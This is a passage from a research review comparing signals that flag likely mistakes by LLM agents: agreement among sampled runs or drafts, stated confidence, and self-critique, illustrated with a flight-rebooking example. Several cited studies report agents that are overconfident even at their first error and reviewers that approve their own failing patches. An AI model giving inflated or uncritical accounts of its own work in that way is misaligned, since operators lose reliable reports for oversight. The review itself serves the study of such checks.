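Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to repair real faults in open-source software. Each model attempted each task five times and could use any shell command. The number of steps varied least for Claude, with a standard deviation equal to 18% of the mean, followed by GPT-5 at 30%, Gemini at 47% and Llama at 69%. The models ranked in the same order on HotpotQA, which suggests that a model that is inconsistent on one kind of task tends to be inconsistent on another.

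Mehta's results don't show that disagreement predicts failure in programming. Success rates are given for only three models on ten of the 50 tasks, and were 58% for Claude, 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama. The more consistent models succeeded more often, but these figures don't compare tasks within a single model, and an operator needs to know which of a model's tasks will fail. The number of steps is also a crude measure of disagreement, since two runs of equal length can change entirely different files.

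*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) also compares whole systems. It finds that the more consistent coding agents were mostly the more successful, but treats consistency and success as separate properties.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* covers tasks closer to the travel agent's. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs. The models had ten simulated tools for email, calendars, contacts and the like. Some tasks were precise, such as finding Alice's email address and telling her that a meeting had moved to 3pm. Others were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

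The experiment measured agreement on tools and on arguments separately. For tools, it counted how many tool names must be added, removed or replaced to turn one run's sequence into another's, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Tool similarity averaged 0.87 over all pairs of runs, while agreement on arguments averaged 0.69.

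When tool similarity was high (at least 0.90), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was low. Agreement on arguments had no significant relationship with correctness (a correlation of 0.12). The paper concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and that failures come from choosing different tools.

That conclusion depends heavily on how the experiment scored the runs. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so a run that skipped one failed and also lowered the tool similarity. Part of the link between disagreement and failure therefore comes from the scoring. The scoring was looser on arguments and checked only a few key values. A different flight number in a booking change matters, though differences in the wording of an email are usually harmless.

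The paper also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and it recommends monitoring only those steps. But even the tasks classed as hard took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge.

Counting distinct sequences works less well on longer tasks. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the count with three newer models in three simulated environments: a household game, an online shop, and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps. The count's AUROC averaged 0.63 overall but was between 0.48 and 0.53 on AppWorld. Runs there averaged 16 to 28 steps, and a single extra look-up makes two sequences distinct, so the count was probably close to its maximum for most tasks, whether they succeeded or failed.

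Ma and colleagues instead compare actions taken in the same situation. In the household game, a situation includes the agent's location, what it is holding and which objects it has already moved. In one task, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 matched, so agreement at that point was 0.44. The software combines these figures across the task, giving more weight to situations that many runs reached. Situations that only one run reached get a score of zero.

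The resulting AUROC averaged 0.81. It was highest in the household game (0.91 to 0.96) and lowest in the online shop (0.64 to 0.72), where successful and failed runs often follow the same short routine of searching, clicking and buying.

Ignoring arguments lowered the AUROC for GPT-5.4-mini from 0.91 to 0.81 in the household game, where the command "go to" has the same name whatever the destination. It made almost no difference on AppWorld, whose many tools have more specific names.

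Some of this accuracy probably comes from the length of the runs, which is known only once they are over. Failed tasks in the household game took 46 to 48 steps, compared with 15 to 23 for successful ones. An agent that wanders for that long reaches situations no other run has reached, which lowers its score. Mehta likewise found that questions with longer runs produced more distinct sequences, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74.

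### What can drafts of a single action predict?

The AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78 on HotpotQA come from comparing finished runs and, for three of the four models, final answers, so they don't apply to a check made before one action. When Mehta used only the agreement between actions at step 2, the AUROC fell to 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama.

Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on about half of the questions. Its accuracy on those was 71.7%, compared with 85.8% on questions where the runs diverged later. But a finer measure, the degree of agreement between runs at step 2, didn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

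Even this isn't quite the same as the check in the flight example, because runs that made different searches at step 1 are in different situations by step 2.

Bouchard and Chauhan came closer to testing whether disagreement predicts failure. They recorded GPT-4o mini's runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks, then returned to each decision and drafted the next action five more times without executing any of the drafts. They measured how often the drafts matched the action the agent had taken and combined the results over each run. The best version of this measure had an AUROC of 0.59 for predicting whether the run succeeded.

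In the main experiment, which covered five models and four sets of tasks, agreement between the actions in complete runs predicted failure better than agreement on the first action alone. Agreement over complete runs had an average AUROC of 0.71, using the best measure for each combination of model and task set. Agreement on the first action averaged 0.54 on the customer-service tasks, because the agent almost always starts with a message to the customer.

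The result of 0.59 is discouraging, but it comes from one fairly weak model that succeeded on only 12 of the 50 tasks. For the same model and tasks, the best comparison of whole runs reached only 0.65 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.81), so this was a difficult setting for any measure of agreement. The drafts also counted as matching if they had the same type and name, even if their arguments differed.

It is also hard for any signal to predict from one step whether a whole run will fail. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 3% chance of an error that ruins the run. About 26% of runs fail, but only 11% of those failures include an error at a given step. Even a perfect detector of errors at that step would have an AUROC of just 0.56 for the whole run. A poor score at step 2 therefore doesn't prove that disagreement among the drafts is uninformative about errors at step 2. This argument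 doesn't apply to the airline result, which combined every step of each run.

Whether disagreement predicts an error in a single action is more relevant to a check on that action. Ye and colleagues tested this directly in function-calling experiments, scoring each call against a reference call without executing anything. With exact matching, the AUROC was 0.73 for three of the four main types of request and 0.66 for requests that needed several calls to the same function. These results are clearly better than guessing, but the models were small and each request was self-contained rather than a step in a long task.

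Drafted tool calls also vary less than answers to ordinary questions, which limits how many errors disagreement can reveal. In the same experiments, the models gave each token in a call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to general-knowledge questions. Samples of a call formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for the answers. In one case, every sampled call to look up Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* wrongly included the year 1882. Ye and colleagues found that the probability of a single call predicted errors slightly better than disagreement among ten sampled calls (AUROC 0.76 against 0.72 on the main types of request combined).

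A little evidence links agreement at single steps to the success of whole tasks. Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, found that steps with high agreement were more common in successful runs, but tested only one small model on 30 simple household tasks.

For the travel agent, these results suggest comparing drafts when it is about to change the booking, not when it starts to search. An error in the booking change does damage at once, and comparing drafts of the change might reveal it. Five matching booking changes are more reassuring than five matching searches, but Ma and colleagues warn against using agreement alone to authorise actions with serious consequences. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend first testing any such signal on the model and tasks in use, because several signals they tried were sometimes higher for failures than for successes.

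### When can an agent rehearse the whole run?

Disagreement between whole runs is the stronger signal, but an agent can use it only where runs are safe to repeat, either because its tools are read-only or because each run gets a separate copy of the environment. For example, a research assistant can answer a question three times and show the answer only if all three agree, as the HotpotQA filter did.

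A programming agent can try out several repairs before it changes the original code. Two different repairs may both be correct, so comparing how the repaired programs behave makes more sense than comparing their text.

Rehearsing bookings, payments and messages requires a simulator that responds like the real service, and seats or prices may change before the real run begins. Bouchard and Chauhan could repeat their conversations because a language model played the customer, but a live agent can't ask a traveller the same question five times and treat the replies as independent. A simulated traveller may also want something the real one doesn't.

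An agent can sometimes rehearse part of a task before it changes anything. The travel agent could start five separate runs, execute only the tool calls that read information, and stop each run when it drafts a state-changing action. The software would then compare five proposed booking changes, each based on its own search. This could reveal disagreement that would not appear among five drafts written after a single search. For example, one run might search the wrong date and propose a different change from the others. None of the experiments described here measured how well such a comparison predicts failure.

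## Is it a better signal than the agent's stated confidence?

Mehta compared the two signals on the same questions and found that agreement between whole runs predicted wrong answers better than stated confidence did. This result doesn't show which signal is better just before a single action. On some tasks, stated confidence also separates good runs from bad ones fairly well.

### How does an agent state its confidence?

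The software adds an instruction to the prompt for the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents write an action, then a confidence between 0 and 1, then an explanation covering their reasons for confidence, their concerns, any missing information and the alternatives they had considered. The travel agent might draft a change to F212, give it a confidence of 0.8, and explain that F212 is the next departure but the traveller didn't mention a time.

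Stated confidence can also refer to the whole task. Mehta waited until a run had finished, then used one extra model call to get a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues asked at every step for the model's confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. Late in long household tasks, the models' stated confidence was too low for individual steps and far too high for the whole task. When an agent is about to change one booking, its confidence in the whole trip is therefore a poor substitute for its confidence in that change.

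Stated confidence is convenient because it can arrive in the same response as the action and works with models whose providers withhold token probabilities. It can also come with a reason. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that a score of 0.45 alone doesn't show how to fix the problem, whereas "I am unsure about the specific date" shows what to look up. A split between drafts that choose F212 and drafts that choose F218 similarly shows that the choice of flight is unsettled. But comparing drafts can't reveal a doubt that never changes the action. All five drafts might choose F212, even though the model, if asked, would mention that the traveller gave no time.

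Nothing ensures that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. It is more text from the same model, usually written after the model has chosen its action. Matsnev suggests that by then the model tends to justify its choice instead of criticising it.

### A comparison on the same questions

Mehta tested both signals on 100 HotpotQA questions, with five runs per question and a confidence rating after each run. The table gives the AUROC for predicting a wrong majority answer. The last column combines the two signals using logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs.

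| Model | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence predicted about as well as guessing for all three models, and adding it to agreement didn't improve the predictions. Mehta suggests that agreement already contains whatever predictive information the confidence ratings have, but the ratings may have had almost none.

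The sample was small. If Claude got about 18 of the 100 questions wrong, in line with its error rate on all 200, the 95% confidence interval around its 0.65 runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.80. The result is more convincing because the difference was in the same direction for all three models.

We can't learn much from this comparison about checking before an agent acts, because both signals could be computed only after the runs had finished. Agreement at step 2 alone was barely better than these ratings at predicting failure.

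### Confidence at every step

Matsnev asked five models to state their confidence before each action was executed. The tests used an online shop, a household game and copies of 11 real websites, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, environment and prompt. In additional versions of the shop and the household game, half the requests were deliberately vague.

The agent's stated confidence was badly calibrated. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the prompt and the tasks, and it was overconfident every time. Matsnev notes that Kaddour and colleagues independently found that agents are overconfident.

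The same stated confidences often ranked runs well. With the simplest prompt, the confidence stated at the last step had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 in the shop and 0.76 to 0.90 in the household game, depending on the model. On the copied websites, GPT-5.1's AUROC was only 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

These results are much better than the ratings on HotpotQA, probably because failure is easier to notice. An agent that is still looking for a mug after dozens of steps has plenty of evidence that the task is going badly, while a wrong answer to a factual question can look like a right one.

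The shop result is also closer to the travel agent's problem, because a successful shopping run ends with a purchase and the agent states its confidence before the software executes it. Some failed runs may never have reached a purchase, though, so the AUROC doesn't show how well the stated confidence separates good purchases from bad ones.

Asking about uncertainty may also make the agent worse at its task. Matsnev compared three setups in which the agent stated its confidence at each step. The first left these statements out of the agent's history, the second kept them, and the third kept them and also asked how completely the user had specified the request. Average success across all the models and tasks fell from 28.6% in the first to 27.8% in the second and 27.0% in the third. Matsnev attributes the decline to a limited reasoning budget, because in some failed runs the agent argued at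 length about whether the request was vague and gave little thought to the action.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each average covers about 2,500 runs, so chance alone could produce a difference of one or two points. The pattern was also inconsistent. In the shop, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 31.9% to 41.8% with the second prompt and fell to 26.1% with the third. Because all three prompts asked for confidence, the comparison can't measure the effect of asking for one number instead of none.

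### When a confidence score only measures length

To score a whole run, software has to combine the scores of the run's steps. Multiplying them seems logical because, if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole run contains no mistake.

The product also shrinks with every step. An agent that states 0.95 at every step has a product of 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40. If failed runs tend to be longer, as they do in the household game, the product will rank them as riskier whatever numbers the agent gives.

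Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidences with random numbers to test whether their apparent predictive power came from the number of steps. In the household game, the products of random numbers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the products of the real confidences. A score based only on the number of steps did better, at 0.96 to 0.99. In the shop, random numbers reached 0.71 to 0.81 and real confidences 0.78 to 0.88, so most of the apparent predictive power could also come from the number of steps. On the copied websites, random numbers did little or no better than guessing.

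(Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product, which should largely cancel the effect of length. But random numbers could hardly have scored so well if the calculation had included the root, so the results appear to describe a plain product.)

### Can stated confidence beat a step counter?

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a simple statistical model that predicts success from the current step number alone. The step number is available while the agent is working, unlike the final length of the run. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success, with each step counted as a separate forecast.

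| Model and task | Stated chance of task success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household game | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household game | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered the same questions in 2.7 steps on average. With such short runs, the step number was no better than guessing, and stated confidence was clearly better. Gemini was also more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.25 against 0.13 for Qwen2.5-32B, although it answered more questions correctly.

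In the household game, which allowed up to 50 steps, the step count was easily the best signal. Successful runs finished early and failing ones ran longer, so reaching step 40 was itself a bad sign. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance (AUROC 0.29), meaning that its higher forecasts tended to come from runs that failed.

The errors also grew over time. Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence averaged 12 percentage points below its chance of success in the first ten steps and 42 points above it in the last ten of the 50 steps. All four combinations of model and task showed overconfidence in the late steps.

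If operators have enough finished runs with known outcomes, they can correct overconfidence through recalibration, which replaces each stated value with the success rate observed for similar values. But recalibration can't make a poor signal rank runs well. For Llama, it reduced the calibration error almost to zero by giving nearly every step the same low forecast, and the AUROC became 0.50.

The most worrying result for a check before acting is that confidence was still high at the agent's first mistake. The household simulator includes an expert planner, so Lin and colleagues could find the first step that took the agent further from its goal. At that step, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence in its action was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.84. Judging from Llama's average scores elsewhere, 0.84 was about its normal level, so its confidence barely changed when the agent went wrong. Only about one in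 ten of these runs went on to succeed. The experiment didn't include sampled drafts, so it doesn't show whether they would have disagreed at that step.

### Token probabilities, samples and stated confidence

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) compares three families of signals. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many leading models don't provide them. Agreement between samples works with any model but requires repeated generation. Stated confidence also works with any model and adds almost no computation, but it has no theoretical basis.

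Token probabilities and agreement among sampled plans both estimate how likely the model is to produce a given action, while a stated confidence of 0.8 has no such definition. This makes agreement easier to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily predict success better.

Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence and token probabilities on simulated customer service for a shop and a phone company, with 114 tasks each. They left out sampling, which they consider too computationally demanding for long tasks. At each turn, the agent stated, without explanation, the probability that its current response or action was correct, and they averaged these probabilities over the run. The last two columns give the AUROC for predicting the outcome.

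| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shop | 51% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, phone company | 52% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5, shop | 45% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2.5, phone company | 97% | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Neither signal was consistently better, and only GPT-4.1's results for the phone company showed a statistically significant correlation with success. Kimi's phone company results are weak evidence either way, since it failed only four tasks.

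In similar customer-service tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan's method of redrafting actions had an AUROC of 0.59, which is within the range for stated confidence here. The models and tasks differed, so the two results can't be ranked. But they give no reason to expect that redrafting every step of a conversation predicts its outcome much better than asking the agent how confident it is.

### Combining votes with stated confidence

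An agent can use both signals. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the agent first writes one action with a confidence and a reason. If the confidence reaches a threshold, 0.85 by default, the software executes the action. Otherwise it discards the draft, gives the model the reason it wrote, and asks for three new drafts that address the concern. It then groups equivalent actions and scores each group:

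score = share of drafts × mean stated confidence

Suppose the travel agent first proposes F212 with a confidence of 0.7, noting that the traveller may prefer the evening. Of the three new drafts, two choose F212, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.7, and one asks the traveller, with a confidence of 0.95. F212 scores 2/3 × 0.65 = 0.43 and the question scores 1/3 × 0.95 = 0.32, so the software books F212. If the two flight drafts had stated 0.4 and 0.5, F212 would have scored 0.30 and the software would have asked the traveller.

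With three drafts, a lone draft can beat two matching ones only if the matching pair's average confidence is below 0.5. That should be rare, because the average confidence of first drafts in these experiments was between 0.74 and 0.82. The formula will therefore usually pick the same action as a plain vote.

The score can also serve as a warning. A 2–1 split can score at most 0.67, which is below the threshold however high the drafts' confidence ratings are. If the agent has been working from only its last few steps, a score below the threshold makes the software load the full history and repeat the process. The software still executes the highest-scoring action in the end, even if the drafts disagree.

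Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 household tasks and 140 shopping tasks.

| Method | Household game | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step, no check | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Confidence and reasons kept in the history, no extra drafts | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Majority vote over six drafts at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Full method | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The full method completed 20 household tasks that the unchecked agent failed, but failed five that the unchecked agent completed. In one of those five, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its low confidence triggered a review. The agent then treated the pen as a possible pencil, moved away and ran out of steps.

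The advantage over plain voting is less certain, because it amounts to about seven household tasks and eight shopping tasks, which could be due to chance. The full method also lets the model revise its drafts and keeps a record of earlier uncertainty in the history, so we can't tell from this comparison whether multiplying votes by confidence helped.

The review also raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs started with high scores and had little room to rise. Sometimes the review made the model more confident in a wrong plan, for example raising its score from 0.5 to 0.9. A high score after a review is therefore weak evidence that the review solved the problem.

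Keeping the agent's stated confidence and reasons in its history cut the calibration error on household tasks from 0.31 to 0.11 in these tests. Matsnev used the same technique with GPT-5.1 and found errors of at least 0.24 on every set of tasks, so operators can't count on the improvement.

A more basic flaw in using stated confidence to decide when to draft again is that a confident mistake never reaches the vote. If the travel agent gives its first draft a confidence of 0.9, the software books F212 without sampling other drafts, which would have chosen F218. The threshold is also hard to set. In one test with the full history, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered a review from 36% to 77%, presumably because many scores fell between those values.

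### Where does each signal have the advantage?

Agreement among samples is a better signal than stated confidence when a wrong result looks as good as a right one. This happens with many factual questions and may happen with bookings, since changing to the wrong flight produces the same kind of confirmation as changing to the right one. Comparing samples can reveal uncertainty that the model's stated confidence misses. The evidence for this is much stronger for whole runs than for single actions.

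Stated confidence is more useful when the agent can see how well the task is going, as in the shop and the household game. It is also practical at every step of a long run, including the many searches where sampling five drafts would rarely be worthwhile. Before relying on it, an operator should check that it beats a step counter on the same tasks.

The agent's explanation of its confidence may be useful even if the number is unreliable. If the travel agent writes that the traveller didn't give a time, the software can ask the traveller for one. High stated confidence is no reason to skip comparing drafts before changing the booking, because it doesn't reveal mistakes the agent is confident about.

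## Is it better than having the agent criticise a single plan?

No experiment has shown that either method gives better warnings overall. Criticising a single plan takes one extra model call and can find a mistake that every sampled plan shares, but critics often approve plans that only look sensible. Sampling more plans reveals alternatives but doesn't show which one is right. Some of the best results come from agents that use both methods and ask a model to judge the options only when the sampled plans disagree.

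### What can each method find?

A single-pass critique returns a verdict on one draft action, often with reasons and sometimes with a replacement action.

Suppose the fare rules in the prompt allow only one change per ticket, and the traveller has already used it. If the model overlooks the rule, all five drafts may choose F212, and their agreement will make the choice look safe. A critic that compares the draft with the fare rules could find the problem, and the software could use the critic's explanation to decide what to do next.

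The critic, by contrast, can miss an ambiguity in the request. If it reads only the F212 draft, the next departure looks like a good answer to "a later one", and nothing in the draft points to the evening flight. A second draft that chooses F218 shows that the request can be read another way. But a 3–1–1 split gives no reason to prefer F218, and the only reason it gives to prefer F212 is that more drafts chose it.

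Neither method can supply a missing fact. If the airline has cancelled F212 and the prompt doesn't mention it, a critic given the same prompt won't have that information either.

Some models never object when asked to criticise their own answers. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested a version of Reflexion in which a model retries a maths question only if it judges its first answer wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged its first answer right on all 300 questions, but its accuracy was 74% on the easier half and 46% on the harder half.

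### Can a model review its own finished work?

Much stronger models also approve too much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three such models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent using the same model then estimated the chance of success.

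The study compared three kinds of estimate. For the first, the agent saw only the task and the original code, before any attempt. For the second, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code changes). For the third, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number. In every case the agent could read files but not run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
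|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction, patch review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before any attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, patch review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error, patch review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The estimates made before any attempt ranked tasks slightly better than the patch reviews did, although the agent had less information when it made them. The differences may be due to chance, because the 95% intervals are wide (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards). But the earlier estimates did better for all three models.

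Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success was 45%, and the agent named the main risk as not knowing the setting's exact internal name. After reading the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

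Asking the reviewer to find bugs can break this pattern. In another task, the standard reviewer gave a one-line fix, which also failed, an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, noticed that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Across all the tasks, the bug-finding instruction reduced the calibration error for every model, but it raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

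GPT's improvement came only from scoring patches lower overall. Its scores fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed, so they separated the two no better than before. Simply recalibrating the ordinary reviews worked far better, giving a calibration error of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, scores fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, which suggests the reviewers were finding real bugs, though neither difference was statistically significant.

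Kaddour and colleagues also found that, before any attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Gemini's estimated chance of success averaged 99%, so nearly all of the shared predictions must have been of success. With the bug-finding instruction, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. All three models were therefore correct on 17% of tasks, up from about 11%, even though they agreed about half as often.

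This result is a reason to distrust agreement that comes from shared optimism. It doesn't show that matching drafts are equally unreliable, because the models agreed on a forecast, not on what to do. Three programmers can all expect to fix a bug and still write different fixes.

Patch review is also indirect evidence about checks before an action. A patch comes from a whole run and averages 107 lines in these tasks, while a booking change is one short call that a critic can compare with the request line by line. The experiment didn't sample alternative patches, so it can't show whether disagreement among them would have revealed the failures.

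### Agreement and critique on the same actions

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) came closer to a direct comparison in *Proxy Confidence*. They measured agreement by sampling each agent's model five times. For the critique, they gave a second model with open weights the request, the tool descriptions and one proposed action, asked whether the action was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes". This is a very limited critique, because the second model writes no reasons.

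Agreement worked well only for models whose drafts varied. On xLAM, a set of requests for tool calls, two models from a closed commercial family repeated the same call in 94% to 96% of samples, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two models from an open-weight family, whose drafts varied more, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81.

The yes-or-no critique was weak on these calls. For the smaller of the two open-weight models, its AUROC was 0.55, well below the AUROC for agreement. The critique is also hard to rely on because its performance depends heavily on how the software reads the answer. For one of the closed models, its AUROC was 0.72 when the critic answered freely but close to chance when the software compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

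The most reliable score on xLAM measured how much seeing the request raised the probability that the second model assigned to each argument. It involved neither a vote nor a critique, and its AUROC for the closed models was 0.72 to 0.77.

The critique did much better than sampling on programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a large open-weight critic had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for agreement between the texts of five programs. Comparing the programs' texts instead of their behaviour puts sampling at a disadvantage. Grouping programs by their results on public tests gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 on two other sets of problems, but this requires running the programs, and the critic never saw any test results.

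The critic also did barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52) when Zhao and colleagues tested it on requests that left out a detail the tool needed, as the flight request does. The agreement test didn't cover such requests, so it is unclear whether comparing drafts would have exposed the missing detail more often.

The critique used less computation than agreement throughout. The critic read one action and produced a single word, which took about an eighth of a second on a 14-billion-parameter model, while agreement needed five full responses from the agent's own model. This makes the critique's advantage on programs more impressive, and its failure on xLAM might have been smaller if the critic had been able to reason before answering.

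### CATTS: judging the drafts only when they disagree

A model can also criticise several drafts together. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) builds this into Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), a method for agents that use websites.

At each step, CATTS samples several candidate actions, such as clicking a link or typing a search. It merges equivalent ones, using a language model to compare typed text, and counts the votes. If there is a clear winner, it executes that action; if the votes are split, it calls the same model again as a judge. It gives the judge the task, the current page, the earlier actions and one example of each candidate, and the judge picks one. CATTS never stops to ask a person, even when the votes are split.

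Lee and colleagues used three benchmarks: WebArena-Lite (165 tasks), Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on 136 real websites) and GoBrowse (341 shorter and easier tasks). The table shows success rates for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with average tokens per task in brackets. The agent sampled five drafts per step on the first two benchmarks and ten on GoBrowse.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | GoBrowse |
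|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, no check | 38.8% (96,000) | 22.6% (169,000) | 86.9% (47,000) |
| Majority vote | 42.4% (460,000) | 20.2% (888,000) | 88.0% (481,000) |
| Judge at every step | 42.8% (442,000) | 27.4% (960,000) | 88.3% (443,000) |
| CATTS | 47.9% (405,000) | 32.0% (922,000) | 90.4% (372,000) |

CATTS had the highest success rate on all three. On WebArena-Lite and GoBrowse it also used fewer tokens than voting, despite the extra calls to the judge, presumably because its runs were shorter. The order was the same for two other models on WebArena-Lite. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, completed 34.5% of tasks with voting, 35.8% with a judge at every step and 40.6% with CATTS.

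The size of the gain is less certain. For WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web, the CATTS results in the table use the best of several thresholds, chosen on the same tasks. Averaged over all thresholds, CATTS scored 45.6% on WebArena-Lite, still higher than either alternative.

Chance seems to produce differences of two or three points on this benchmark, so gaps that small mean little. With five drafts, the strictest thresholds skip the judge only when all five match. That should be equivalent to judging every step, because a judge with one option can only pick that option. Yet these settings completed 45.5% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for judging every step.

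### What happens when the judge overrules a strong majority?

Lee and colleagues examined 495 runs in which the judge decided every step. They looked for steps where the leading action was more than 70 percentage points ahead of the runner-up and the judge chose something else. Runs with no such step succeeded 46.9% of the time, those with at least one succeeded 35.0% of the time, and those with two or more succeeded 29.6% of the time.

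In one run, the agent was looking for meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of its ten drafts scrolled down the page, where the right category was. The judge clicked on "Pantry Staples" instead, and the run failed.

These figures don't prove that overruling caused the failures, because a run that is already going badly tends to last longer, which gives the judge more chances to overrule a majority. But a second comparison supports a causal explanation. Judging every step was 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks where the drafts mostly agreed, and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with more disagreement.

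A simple formula explains why a judge can help at some steps and do harm at others. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates the mistakes a check repairs from the correct actions it spoils. Let e be the share of checked actions that are wrong, r the share of those that the check replaces with a right one, and h the share of correct actions that it replaces with a wrong one. The average gain per checked action is

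gain = e × r − (1 − e) × h

Suppose a judge repairs half of the wrong actions and spoils a tenth of the correct ones. If 40 of 100 actions are wrong, it repairs 20 and spoils 6, a net gain of 14. If only 10 are wrong, it repairs 5 and spoils 9, a net loss of 4. Even ignoring the compute it uses, this judge improves the results only on steps where more than about 17% of the actions are wrong. Disagreement between drafts helps to find those steps.

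The formula also shows that detecting mistakes is not enough to improve outcomes. Sethi tested a check that reworded the prompt three times and measured how often the model repeated its first answer. With a small model, this check separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). But it didn't change the outcome of any task, and it used more than four times as many model calls as a single answer.

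An agent doesn't have to sample drafts to decide when to request a critique. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) computed the model's probability for each action allowed at a step and called a critic only if the probabilities were spread out or the top two were close. In a household game, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 78.3% of tasks this way, using 56,000 tokens per task. With a critic at every step, it completed 62.0% and used 282,000 tokens per task. With no critic, it completed 33.0%.

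All three versions also learned from their successful runs during the test, so the figures don't apply to an ordinary agent with a critic added. With the same kind of learning, a different critic that intervened at every step reached 74.2% using 341,000 tokens. So constant criticism doesn't always do much harm, but it uses far more computation.

Unlike a measure of disagreement, a critic can find a mistake that all the drafts share. But CATTS skips the judge when the drafts agree, and a judge that reviews those steps replaces good actions. Before the travel agent changes a booking, its software could let a critic hold back a unanimous action without letting it choose another one. A mistaken objection would then cause a short delay instead of a wrong flight. In all the experiments above, the judge or critic could replace the action, so they don't measure how well this would work.

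### Which is the better use of the same computation?

Mirzaei compared critique with sampling on maths questions, not actions, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison matched each method with a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens, counting those in the critiques.

None of the methods tested was reliably better than voting when both used the same amount of computation. In one of them, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine was less accurate than voting by 3.6 points on school maths and 6.3 points on competition maths.

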